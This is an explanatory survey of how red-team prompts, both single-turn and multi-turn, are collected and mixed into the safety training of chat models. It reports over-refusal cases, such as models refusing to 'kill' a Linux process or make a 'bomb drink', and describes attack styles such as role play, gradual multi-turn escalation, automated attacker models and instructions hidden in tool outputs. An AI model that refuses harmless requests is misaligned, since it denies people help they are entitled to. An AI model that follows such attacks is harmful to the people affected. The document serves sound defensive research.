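# Mixing single-turn and multi-turn attacks in the safety training data of chat models

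## What is a red-team dataset, and how does safety training use it?

A red-team dataset is a collection of prompts or conversations written by people or programs to draw unsafe answers from an AI chat model. The name comes from computer security, where a red team plays the attacker so that defenders can find weaknesses early. Many of these datasets also include the model's replies, ratings of their harmfulness, or safe replacement answers. Developers use the datasets to both test and train models. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) defines red teaming as probing a language model for harmful outputs and then updating the model to avoid them.

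A chat model needs safety training because learning to predict text and then follow instructions does not in itself teach it to refuse harmful ones. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Meta's chat model of the same name. When a user asked for a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars, an early version wrote a usable one, in which a robbed traveller begs for the money to get home. A later version, after more safety training, declined and explained why.

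### Terms and measures

A direct request openly asks for something harmful, as the scam email prompt does. A disguised request asks for the same thing but hides the harm behind a framing, a role or a story. A harmless look-alike resembles one of these but asks for nothing wrong. For example, someone who wants to recognise a scam email uses most of the same words as someone who wants to send one. A single-turn attack consists of one user message, while a multi-turn attack runs over several, with the model's replies in between.

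Papers use the word "adversarial" in two senses. In the broad sense, an adversarial prompt is any prompt written to draw out an unsafe answer, even if the request is direct. Touvron and colleagues use the word this way, and their roughly 2,000 adversarial test prompts include both single messages and conversations. In the narrow sense, only disguised prompts count. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced a large public training set called WildJailbreak, labels direct requests "vanilla" and disguised ones "adversarial". It also has a category of "adversarial benign" prompts, which look like disguised attacks but carry no harmful intent, a label that would contradict itself in the broad sense. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) sorts its data under the same labels. A report that "adversarial data" made a model safer could therefore mean that someone added red-team prompts where there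 had been none, or that someone added disguised prompts to a set that already had plenty of direct ones.

Studies in this literature often report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a judge rates as having produced a harmful answer, so lower is safer. If 30 of 200 attempts succeed, the ASR is 15%. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for certain phrases, or another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the term's meaning shifts between studies and even within them. For instance, some researchers take one answer per prompt, while others sample many and count the worst. Readers may therefore be unable to tell which model is safer by comparing a 15% ASR from one paper with a 30% ASR from another.

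Over-refusal is the opposite failure, in which the model refuses a harmless request because it looks harmful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reprints a well-known early case in which a user asked how to "kill" a Linux process, meaning how to stop a running program, and the model replied that it could not help to harm Linux processes "or any other living being". Touvron and colleagues count only refusals made on irrelevant safety grounds, so they would not count a model's refusal to join a video call because it has no camera.

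A model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero but is useless, so ASR should be read alongside the rate at which the model complies with harmless requests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam, a current model whose weights anyone can download, refuses or steers away from 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

### One prompt, three ways into training

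The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. Someone pairs the scam email prompt with a safe answer, perhaps a refusal that explains the harm and offers help with spotting fraud. Training then raises the probability that the model assigns to each successive piece of that answer, given everything before it. Developers usually exclude the prompt from the loss, the number that training is designed to reduce. Touvron and colleagues, for example, set the loss to zero on the user's words, so the model learns to write the refusal but not requests for scam emails. An SFT example contains only a good answer, so training doesn't compare it with a bad one.

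The comparison comes from a preference pair, which is two answers to the same prompt with the better one marked. Here a model might produce one answer that declines and another that contains the email, and an annotator marks the refusal. Ganguli and colleagues collected the same information by having red-teamers pick the more harmful of two candidate replies after each turn.

Developers use such pairs to train a reward model, which is usually a language model with its word-predicting output layer swapped for one that produces a single score. Write x for the prompt, y for an answer and r(x, y) for the score. The standard ranking loss for one pair is

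```
loss = -log σ( r(x, y_chosen) - r(x, y_rejected) )
```

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(-z)) squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons, which assumes that the chance of a judge preferring one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores.

Suppose the reward model gives the refusal a score of 2.0 and the scam email 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the refusal is σ(1.5), or about 0.82. The loss is -log(0.82), or about 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the difference becomes -1.5, the probability falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70, more than eight times as much. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss, so the pairs it scores in the wrong order affect it most.

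Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. A preference pair therefore shows that one answer is better than the other, but not whether either is good. In 35% of the safety comparisons that Touvron and colleagues collected, both answers were unsafe, so the reward model learned from those pairs which of two bad answers was less bad.

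The same prompt can then enter training a third time, with no answer attached. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chat model writes its own answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In symbols, training looks for the model π that maximises

```
average of r(x, y)  -  β × KL(π, π_ref)
```

over the prompts and the answers that π itself writes. The second term is a penalty. KL divergence measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of a reference model π_ref, normally the model as it stood after SFT, and β sets how much that movement costs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain the reason for it: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it has seen, so a chat model that wanders too far can collect high scores for poor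 answers. It also keeps the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring replies.

Dataset composition affects RLHF differently from SFT because the developer chooses the answers in SFT, but in RLHF chooses the prompts and a reward model, whose training data determine which replies score well. If refusals won every comparison in that data, the reward model is unlikely to give a low score to a refusal when someone asks how to report a scam.

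Preference pairs for harmless prompts therefore have to rank a helpful answer above a refusal. The training data in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) did not do this at first. They combine 10,000 pairs for harmful prompts, where a refusal is preferred to a harmful answer, with 10,000 pairs for harmless ones. In the first version of the harmless pairs, both answers were helpful and one was better, so these pairs did nothing to discourage refusal. The second version replaced the worse answer with a refusal so that the model would learn to prefer helping.

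Around the launch of ChatGPT, the standard recipe was SFT, then a reward model, then RLHF. Lambert, whose textbook runs up to November 2026, now treats RLHF as one part of a longer process. Several recent developers train a set of specialist models, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning, and then merge their skills into one final model. Red-team prompts can still be used as SFT examples, as pairs or as bare prompts, but possibly at several points in training.

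### Preference training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chat model on preference pairs and skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the RLHF objective above and worked out what the best possible model would look like for any given reward. They then turned the equation round, so that it gives the reward in terms of the model. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward of an answer equals β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], where π(y|x) is the probability that the model assigns to answer y after prompt x. In a pair, both answers share a prompt, so the extra term cancels. Putting this expression into the ranking loss in place of the scores gives

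```
loss = -log σ( β log[ π(y_chosen|x) / π_ref(y_chosen|x) ]
             - β log[ π(y_rejected|x) / π_ref(y_rejected|x) ] )
```

The overall form is the same, but it now uses a measure of how much more likely an answer has become since training began instead of a score.

The scam email example can be worked through with invented numbers. The reference model gives the refusal a log-probability of -40 and the email -30, so it strongly favours writing the email. At the first step, the model being trained is identical to the reference, so both logarithms in the loss are zero and the loss is 0.69, as it is for every pair in the dataset. After some training, the refusal's log-probability has risen by 5 to -35 and the email's has fallen by 8 to -38. The difference between these changes is 13, which a β of 0.1 scales to 1.3, and the loss falls to 0.24.

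That loss would also be 0.24 if the refusal had lost 5 and the email had lost 18. Both answers would then be less likely than before, so other answers would have to be more likely. Lambert describes a variant that adds an SFT-like term to keep the chosen answer likely, not just more likely than the rejected one.

RLHF keeps sampling new answers from the model during training, so it can catch bad habits that no annotator ever saw. Basic DPO learns only from the answers already in its preference pairs. Its results therefore depend heavily on which rejected answers the makers of a red-team dataset choose, for both harmful and harmless prompts.

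### What changes in a conversation

In all these formulas, x stands for the whole history when the prompt is part of a conversation. If a user has written three messages and the model has replied to the first two, x contains all five, and y is the third reply. The reward model of Touvron and colleagues takes the earlier turns as input along with the latest message. Multi-turn data are fairly common. Touvron and colleagues counted an average of 3.9 turns per dialogue in Meta's preference examples and 3.0 in Anthropic's public harmlessness pairs.

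A multi-turn example therefore also teaches the model how to treat its own earlier replies. Suppose two conversations end with the same explicit request for a scam email and the same refusal. In the first, the model's earlier replies gave ordinary advice on avoiding fraud, so training on it teaches the model to refuse even after it has been cooperating appropriately. In the second, the model's previous reply had already drafted the opening lines of the scam, so the model learns to stop even after it has started to comply. A dataset in which every earlier reply is a refusal teaches neither lesson, and mostly trains the model to keep refusing once it has already refused.

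A single-turn example has no earlier replies in x, so it can't directly teach the model anything about them. Its effects might still carry over to conversations, but that has to be tested. One reason for doubt is that *TRACE* (2026) describes multi-turn attacks as exploiting a history that the model itself helps to build.

The developer also has to decide which replies to train on. Lambert lists two common practices in SFT: computing the loss on the final reply alone, or on every reply by the model. If an earlier reply contains a slip, the second practice trains the model to imitate it.

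### Eight kinds of example

Every prompt in a safety training set is harmful or harmless, direct or disguised, and delivered in one message or over several. That makes eight combinations, and the scam email example can be written to fit each one.

| | Harmful: the model should refuse | Harmless: the model should help |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, one message | An open request for a scam email | A question about the warning signs of a scam email |
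| Disguised, one message | A request for the same email behind a framing that hides its purpose | An equally elaborate framing around a request for a fraud-awareness poster |
| Direct, several messages | A chat about online fraud in which the user eventually asks openly for a scam email | A chat about a suspicious email, ending in a request for help with a letter to the bank |
| Disguised, several messages | A conversation that works towards a scam email without ever asking for one openly | A long role play about a fraud investigator, ending in advice for victims |

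Real datasets rarely cover the grid evenly. WildJailbreak has about 262,000 examples, all in the top two rows: 50,050 direct harmful prompts, 50,050 direct harmless ones, 82,728 disguised harmful ones and 78,706 disguised harmless ones. The bottom half is empty because each example is a single prompt with a response.

The categories are also less distinct than they look in a table. *WildTeaming at Scale* uses direct harmless prompts that share keywords with unsafe ones or touch on sensitive topics, while *Reasoned Safety Alignment* describes the same category only as innocuous queries. Those would be different training sets under one label, because a request for a pancake recipe doesn't help a model learn to tell a request for a scam from a question about scams. The distinction between direct and disguised requests is also less clear in conversations, because spreading a request over several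 messages is a way of hiding it. A researcher who adds multi-turn attacks to a set of direct single-turn requests may therefore be changing both the number of turns and whether the requests are disguised.

### The share of general data

Developers of useful chat models mix red-team data with general data, meaning ordinary examples of helpfulness and instruction-following such as summaries, code and cooking advice. The share of general data is a fourth choice, and it varies widely. For its main experiment, *WildTeaming at Scale* combined 200,000 safety examples, 50,000 from each of its four categories, with 300,000 general ones, so safety data made up 40% of the examples. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* tested mixes with 70% to 95% benign examples and the rest refusals. It also trained on refusals alone as a deliberate worst case.

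Example counts can mislead, because developers can give one group more weight than another. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, reports both the number of examples in each group and the group's share of the training signal. Its SFT data contain 56,258 disguised harmful prompts and 22,446 disguised harmless ones. But the harmful group supplies 2.0% of the training signal and the harmless group 2.5%, so each harmless example counts for roughly three times as much as a harmful one. In the DPO stage, there are more pairs for the disguised harmless prompts (7,817) than for the disguised harmful ones (1,698).

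Adding a large amount of general data to safety training does not necessarily prevent over-refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compares about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a widely used general instruction set, with 248 harmless examples that contain the same cues as the harmful training prompts. Words such as "inject" and "execute" are cues of this sort, because they sound alarming but are routine in database work. Training with Alpaca consistently produced strong over-refusal, while the small matched set gave a much better balance between safety and helpfulness. The models came from the older Llama and Qwen families, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems, but the likely reason for it is not specific to those models. General data such as cooking advice and summaries rarely contains the words that set off a refusal, and a model that sees those words only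 in harmful prompts can learn to refuse the words themselves.

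## How are the prompts collected, and what do developers disclose about the mix?

The earliest large red-team datasets consist of conversations between paid workers and a model. Developers later gave annotators topics and attack styles to cover, and then began using models to write the prompts. The collection method affects how many prompts are direct, how many are disguised, and how many are part of a longer conversation.

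### Crowdworkers in open conversation

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers in the United States, most of them recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They asked the workers to make an AI assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", to keep to one topic per conversation and to avoid obvious profanity, but otherwise let them choose their approach. They also asked for four turns per conversation, each a message and a reply, but did not enforce that number. Most conversations had one to four turns, and some had more.

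The workers also labeled the data. They picked the more harmful reply after each turn and rated their own success from 0 to 4 at the end of each conversation. The ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, and on average workers reported success about 35% of the time.

Other people often disagreed with those ratings. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 conversations and measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Across the reviewers and the original worker, kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the scale was reduced to success or failure. A developer who trains only on the "successful" attacks is relying heavily on one person's judgement of each conversation.

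The dataset is also less varied than its size suggests. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some of them, who were paid per conversation, reused a template and changed a word or two. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for malicious code, although the models had learned some programming. Anthropic's staff had found that role play, a common way to disguise a request, could get harmful answers from the RLHF model, but the released data contain no role-play attacks.

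The data also depends on which model the workers attacked. Nearly half of the attacks (17,739) targeted one 52-billion-parameter model whose only protection was a set of example conversations showing helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Anthropic collected so many because it needed the comparisons to train its reward model. Only 3,081 targeted the RLHF model of the same size. A worker who gets a harmful answer by asking openly has little reason to disguise the request, so attacks on a weakly defended model probably include more direct requests than attacks on a well-defended one.

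### Meta's grid of topics and styles

For Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta gave its annotators more structure. Each prompt combined a risk category with an "attack vector", Meta's term for the style of the request. The three risk categories were criminal activity, hateful or harmful activity, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine and law. The styles included false premises, role play, misspelling and languages other than English. A team using such a grid can see, for example, that it has many openly worded requests about theft but few role plays about medical advice, and can ask annotators for more of those role plays.

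The grid had no separate dimension for the number of turns. Meta's later red-team exercises included extended dialogues, but as another attack style. A dataset organised this way can cover every topic and attack style without including each style in both single messages and conversations.

Meta's annotators at first wrote both the prompt and a safe answer, for use in SFT. Meta stopped after a few thousand examples because the model's own safe answers were often more detailed than the annotators'. From then on, annotators wrote a prompt and picked the safest of several model answers. Meta used these choices to train a safety reward model and reused the prompts in RLHF.

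More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law, took part in separate red-team exercises. Meta trained on conversations from these exercises and tracked how many prompts each person found per hour that drew a violating answer. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the number fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. This measure lets attackers change their approach as the model improves, unlike a fixed list of test prompts.

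### What an average number of turns leaves out

These datasets already included conversations. The averages come from a table Meta published that covers its own preference data and several public datasets.

| Preference data | Comparisons | Average turns per dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 122,387 | 3.0 |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 43,966 | 3.0 |
| Meta, safety and helpfulness together | 1,418,091 | 3.9 |
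| OpenAI, summarisation | 176,625 | 1.0 |

Anthropic's harmlessness data have the same average length as its helpfulness data, in which workers were looking for ordinary help. The length may therefore reflect how Anthropic set up the task, so we can't conclude from the table that the harmlessness data consist mostly of three-turn attacks. Meta's figure of 3.9 combines safety and helpfulness data, so it doesn't give the length of the safety conversations.

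An average also doesn't show how much the number of turns varies. It is 3.0 if every conversation has three turns, and also if half have one turn and half have five. The average also depends on whether conversations or preference pairs are counted. If an annotator compares two replies after every turn of a five-turn conversation, that conversation produces five preference pairs with one, two, three, four and five turns. These pairs also average 3.0 turns, and one of them is a single-turn example.

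The largest gap concerns what happens in the earlier turns. In one three-turn conversation, a user might openly ask for three different insults. In another, the user might ask for a scam email, get a refusal and repeat the request twice. In a third, the user might start with harmless questions about fraud and move towards the scam step by step. All three have the same length, but only the third builds up over the turns. Ganguli and colleagues scored every reply in light of the conversation before it. These scores can show where a conversation first went wrong, but not whether the earlier turns helped cause the failure. Testing that would require sending the final message on its own and comparing the answers.

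Meta was more specific about its tests than about its training data. Its human evaluation used 1,351 single-turn prompts and 623 multi-turn ones, so just under a third were multi-turn.

### One model writes prompts and another trains on them

Human red-teaming is slow and expensive, and its results go out of date as the model changes. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, automated most of the work. The name stands for Multi-round Automatic Red-Teaming. The researchers, most of them at Meta, wrote about 2,400 seed prompts by hand using the Llama 2 categories and styles, and set aside roughly 700 for testing. They trained one copy of a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model as an attacker and another as the target. Each round had four steps:

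1. The attacker wrote new prompts similar to ones that had worked in the previous round.
2. The target answered them.
3. Two reward models scored each answer, one for safety and the other for helpfulness.
4. Prompts that drew unsafe answers became training data for the attacker. Answers that scored well on both measures became SFT data for the target, along with their prompts.

The helpfulness score kept bare refusals out of the target's training data. In one example from the paper, the target refused to write a tweet that stereotyped the residents of San Francisco. The refusal scored 0.91 for safety but 0.27 for helpfulness, so it was excluded. Another prompt asked what someone hoping to avoid taxes might ask an accountant. The target warned that avoiding tax is illegal and listed questions about lawful savings. That answer scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness and went into the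 training set.

The same selection limits what the target can learn, because it trains only on its own good answers. If it answers a prompt unsafely, the prompt goes to the attacker and the target has no safe answer to learn from. It can improve only by learning from similar prompts that it handles well. To work around this, Ge and colleagues added a safety instruction to the prompts in the first round to get enough usable answers, and in the last round they sampled several answers per prompt.

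Over four rounds, the share of unsafe answers to the held-out seed prompts fell from 31.4% to 4.8%, according to the safety reward model. Human raters found a smaller drop, from 17.2% to 8.0%. The human figures are more reliable because the safety reward model also chose the training answers, so the target model may have learned to give answers that the reward model overrates. On a separate set of Anthropic red-team prompts, the human-rated share fell from 12.1% to 4.9%. Helpfulness fell by 3% to 4% between the first and fourth rounds on the researchers' own test and barely changed on a public one.

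The attacker's new prompts drew unsafe answers 29.7% of the time in the first round and 31.9% in the second, even though the target had become safer on the fixed tests. By the fourth round the rate was 10.2%, and Ge and colleagues stopped because too few useful examples were left for another round. They suggested that people or other automated methods would have to find the remaining weaknesses. Every attack was a single message, and they left multi-turn contests between the two models to future work.

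### What developers of open models disclose now

The most detailed current account is *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. It lists the number of prompts from each source for the "Think" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The safety prompts come from three public collections, CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. CoCoNot covers requests that a model should decline, some for reasons unrelated to safety. WildGuardMix was built to train a safety classifier.

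| Source | SFT, 7B model | SFT, 32B model | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | 10,227 | 9,549 | 927 |
| WildGuardMix | 38,315 | 36,673 | 5,338 |
| WildJailbreak | 41,100 | 40,002 | 5,616 |
| All safety data | 89,642 | 86,224 | 11,881 |
| Whole mix | 2,268,468 | 2,253,916 | 200,000 |
| Safety share | 4.0% | 3.8% | 5.9% |

These shares are far below the 40% in the main *WildTeaming at Scale* experiment, but the two mixes have different purposes. Much of the Olmo data is mathematics and code, and the developers included up to 16 solutions to the same problem. Safety prompts therefore make up a larger share of the distinct prompts than of the examples. The published counts don't separate WildJailbreak's four categories, so they don't show how many disguised prompts the models saw, or how many harmless look-alikes balanced them.

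The DPO figures also need caution, because a pair may not contrast a refusal with a harmful answer. For each prompt, the developers took the preferred answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. The larger model usually gives better answers, but both might refuse a scam request, or both might comply. During this stage, the score of the 32B model being trained rose only from 64.8 to 65.3 on the developers' safety tests.

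Olmo 3's largest safety gain came during reinforcement learning, which used 104,869 prompts for mathematics, code, instruction-following and general chat, with no separate safety category. The safety score was 68.8 after the first run on these data and 83.6 after a much longer run. Some safety prompts may be present under another label, since part of the chat data comes from the training set for Tülu 3, an earlier model whose safety prompts Olmo 3 reuses. Better instruction-following might also have helped. The number of examples labelled "safety" is therefore a poor guide to where a model's safety came from.

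The developers tested adding up to 100,000 safety examples to a small base mix, but they published results only for general ability, not for robustness or over-refusal. The average over nine benchmarks rose from 39.2 to 40.9. Almost all of the gain came from one chat benchmark, probably because the base mix contained only mathematics, code and science, with no ordinary conversation. The results suggest that the safety data did little harm to general ability.

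NVIDIA, which develops the Nemotron models, names many of its sources but gives fewer numbers. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) lists 4,000 safety examples for SFT, alongside 822,000 conversations about using tools. The safety examples came from an earlier model's data, and their prompts came from four public sets: Nemotron Content Safety v2, Gretel Safety Alignment v1, Harmful Tasks and Red-Team-2K. According to the report on that earlier model, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA varied the refusals by topic. For example, it steered answers to prompts about self-harm towards suicide prevention resources.

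*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a broader collection. NVIDIA kept the four public sources and added synthetic prompts about demographic bias and copyright, along with prompts meant to provoke over-refusal. It also widened the range of disguised attacks. Classifiers help determine whether each prompt should get a supportive reply with helpline details, a short refusal, or help with only the harmless part of the request. The SFT mix has more than 7 million examples, but the description of the safety data doesn't give the number of safety examples.

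For reinforcement learning, NVIDIA added one set of tasks that targets over-refusal and another that targets disguised attacks. An automated process rewrote seed prompts from the SFT data, tried them on an early version of the model and kept those that often succeeded. This resembles the first half of a MART round, but MART's attacker kept learning as the target improved, while NVIDIA collected these prompts by attacking one early checkpoint.

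Example counts can also mislead because safety answers are often short and reasoning answers are long. *Nemotron 3 Super* first averages the SFT loss so that every token (a word or piece of a word) has equal weight, then switches to giving every conversation equal weight. Suppose a mix contains 40 refusals of 500 tokens each and 960 mathematics solutions of 10,000 tokens each. The refusals are 4% of the examples, so they get 4% of the weight when conversations count equally. When tokens count equally, they get about 0.2%, because they supply only 20,000 of the 9.62 million tokens.

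Reinforcement learning adds another filter. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an experiment, separate from the training of the main Qwen models, on a small Qwen chat model. The researchers had the model answer each harmful prompt in WildJailbreak, whether direct or disguised, eight times. They then dropped every prompt whose eight answers were all safe or all unsafe.

The reason is that such methods compare answers to the same prompt with each other. In the version *Olmo 3* uses, the training signal for an answer is its reward minus the average reward for that prompt. If a safe answer gets a reward of 1 and an unsafe one gets 0, six safe answers out of eight give an average of 0.75. Each safe answer then gets a signal of +0.25 and each unsafe one -0.75. When all eight are safe or all eight are unsafe, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

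Of roughly 133,000 harmful prompts, only 13,700 passed the filter when the model reasoned before answering, and 6,700 when it didn't. The same public dataset can therefore produce quite different training sets for two models, or even for two modes of one model. The filter discards both the prompts the model already handles reliably and those on which it always fails. Better training would matter most for the prompts on which it always fails, and MART had trouble with them too.

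The Olmo 3 Think counts and the descriptions of safety data in *Nemotron 3 Super* and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* don't show how many attacks, if any, run over several user messages. They also don't list XGuard-Train or SafeMTData, two public sets of multi-turn safety data, as sources.

To produce conversations in bulk for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA had a language model play a user who asks for clarification, challenges assumptions or applies an answer to a new problem. That description concerns general chat data. The report also describes safety data for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In each example, the user makes a harmless request, and a tool returns text, such as a support ticket or a résumé, with a malicious instruction hidden in it. The exchange has several steps, but the user never attacks the model. This training therefore teaches the model which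 text to distrust, but doesn't directly prepare it for a user who works towards a harmful request over several messages.

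## How much safety data is enough, and what does it cost in refusals?

Safety examples make up about 4% of the SFT data for Olmo 3 and 40% of the main mix in *WildTeaming at Scale*. Comparing the two models wouldn't show which share is better, because the models differ in almost every other way. A fairer test, like the one Meta ran for Llama 2 in 2023, changes the amount of safety data and keeps the rest of the training the same.

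### Adding safety data to a fixed amount of general data

Touvron and colleagues kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a pool of about 100,000 safety examples. Even the full pool made up only about 10% of the combined examples.

| Share of the safety pool | Safety examples (approximate) | Share of the whole mix |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
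| 10% | 10,000 | 1.1% |
| 25% | 25,000 | 2.7% |
| 50% | 50,000 | 5.3% |
| 100% | 100,000 | 10% |

The mean safety score rose as the amount of safety data grew, and answers with very low scores gradually disappeared. The mean helpfulness score stayed level. Touvron and colleagues suggest that 900,000 helpfulness examples were already enough to protect it.

The paper describes this as an experiment on "the RLHF stage", but its recipe is for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the pretrained model is trained for two passes through the mix. The results are therefore best read as evidence about SFT. They don't show what happens when a developer changes the share of red-team prompts in reinforcement learning. Meta had stopped collecting hand-written SFT examples at 27,540, so most of the million examples must have come from elsewhere, possibly its preference data.

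Meta used its own reward models for the scoring. The safety reward model matched annotators' preferences on only 64.5% of held-out safety pairs, but on 94.3% of those where annotators had rated one answer significantly better. In a separate check, average reward scores rose with human quality ratings. The scores are probably reliable enough to establish a trend across six models, but individual scores can be misleading.

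In one of Meta's examples, a user asks the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza, who thinks pineapple on it is an "abomination", and then invites her out for a slice. The models trained with up to half of the safety pool played along. The model trained with all of it declined and objected to the word "abomination". Its reply scored 0.04 for helpfulness and 0.70 for safety, against 0.81 and 0.44 for the model trained with half the pool. The safety reward model scored the pointless refusal higher, so part of the rise in safety scores may reflect extra caution rather than better judgement.

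Refusals like this hardly affect the average helpfulness score if they are rare. Touvron and colleagues used a classifier to detect refusals in the answers to their ordinary helpfulness prompts, and found false refusals on about 0.05% of the prompts even when the model was trained on all the safety data. If each false refusal lowered an answer's helpfulness score by 0.8 points, the mean would fall by 0.0004.

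They also wrote 210 borderline prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". The false-refusal rate rose on both sets as safety data was added, but it was far higher on the borderline prompts. In one case, the model refused to help someone make a "bomb drink" for a party. The extra refusals therefore mainly affect people whose harmless questions contain alarming words, and most of them won't show up on a general helpfulness benchmark.

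Later work suggests that the first safety examples bring most of the benefit. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), Bianchi and colleagues found in 2023 that training data with about 5% refusals was often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that adding more safety examples brought diminishing safety gains and noticeably more refusals on XSTest, a public set of harmless prompts with alarming wording.

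### Ordinary data in the safety reward model

Meta trained the safety reward model on all of its own safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness data, plus helpfulness comparisons that made up 10% of the total. Touvron and colleagues found the helpfulness data especially useful for pairs in which both answers were safe.

Both responses were safe in 47% of Meta's safety comparisons, while only 18% paired a safe response with an unsafe one. If two replies to a request for a scam email both refuse, but one is a single curt sentence and the other explains how to recognise fraud, the annotator has to choose between them on grounds other than harmfulness. Helpfulness comparisons train the reward model to make this kind of choice. Without them, RLHF might do little to encourage the more useful refusal.

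### From no safety data to nothing else

Meta's largest safety share was 10%. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) tested shares of 0%, 15% and 100%. They fine-tuned an early version of Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model from Cohere that had no particular safety training, and tested it in six languages. The 0% mix had 60,000 general examples, the 15% mix had 35,457 examples in total, and the 100% mix had 5,457 safety examples. These sizes imply that the 15% and 100% mixes had the same number of safety examples, so the main difference between them is the roughly 30,000 general examples in the 15% mix.

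The same team published the scores for all three mixes in a follow-up, *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024). Changes in harmful answers are relative to the starting model. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the new model's answer to the starting model's on ordinary prompts.

| Safety share | Harmful answers, SFT | Win rate, SFT | Harmful answers, DPO | Win rate, DPO |
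|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | -41.4% | 70.0% | -39.2% | 70.7% |
| 15% | -56.6% | 67.4% | -54.7% | 71.0% |
| 100% | -64.4% | 64.8% | -68.2% | 75.0% |

The starting model gave harmful answers to 31.3% of the test prompts, so the reductions from SFT leave rates of about 18%, 14% and 11%.

The largest drop came from general data with no safety examples. Many of the general answers came from Command R+, a finished chat model, and GPT-4 chose the better answer in each pair. The starting model probably picked up some caution from these answers along with their style. Developers may therefore need fewer safety examples if their general data come from chat models that already answer safely.

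With SFT, the win rate fell as expected, by about five points between the 0% and 100% safety mixes, but the best DPO win rate came from the model trained only on safety data. This is weak evidence that safety data improve general ability, because GPT-4 both picked the preferred answers in the safety pairs and judged the tests. DPO may partly have taught the model to give answers that GPT-4 rates highly.

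With the 15% mix, however, the score for translating out of English fell from 32.3 to 29.5 after SFT, and to 25.7 after DPO. Aakanksha and colleagues attribute the drop to the lack of translation examples in the training data, so the safety examples may not be the cause. Neither the win rate nor the translation score measures refusals of borderline prompts like Meta's.

The absolute rates depend heavily on the judge. On a sample of prompts, human annotators rated 25.6% of the SFT model's answers as harmful, while GPT-4 rated 11.2% as harmful. Both ranked the starting model and the three trained models they compared in the same order, so the comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute rates.

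The follow-up also tested a way to avoid choosing a ratio before training. Aakanksha and colleagues trained one model on general data and another on safety data, then combined their weights. The best-balanced merging method beat the 15% mix on both measures. It reduced harmful answers by 58.2% for SFT and 57.8% for DPO, with win rates of 72.6% and 78.0%. Simple averaging was worse than the mix on safety, reducing harmful answers by 49.1% for SFT. If the mixes were the same size as before, the merged models also drew on twice as many general examples as the 15% mix, which might explain some of the gain in win rate.

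### Matching attacks with harmless look-alikes

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* found that even a large amount of general data may not prevent over-refusal. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) tested the effect of pairing each attack in the training data with a harmless prompt that looks like an attack. They used two Llama 3 chat models, with 8 and 3 billion parameters, that Meta had already trained for safety.

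They began by finding attacks that sometimes succeed against the model. They took 5,000 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and had the model answer each one 64 times. Three safety classifiers judged each answer by majority vote. A prompt's hardness is the share of its answers that were harmful, so a prompt with 16 harmful answers out of 64 scores 0.25.

The 8B model never failed on 2,607 of the prompts and always failed on five. Gupta and colleagues dropped both groups, as the Qwen3Guard experiment did. The five also had no safe answers to copy. A stronger model could supply them, but Gupta and colleagues left that to future work. For each of the remaining 2,388 prompts, they picked one of the model's own safe answers at random as the SFT target.

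They then trained one version on the hardest half of these prompts, another on a random half, and a control on ordinary harmless prompts, using 1,194 prompts for each. For the 8B model, the hardest half contained the prompts that drew harmful answers at least about 9% of the time. Most prompts in the easier half had each drawn three or fewer harmful answers in 64 tries, so the model had little left to learn from them.

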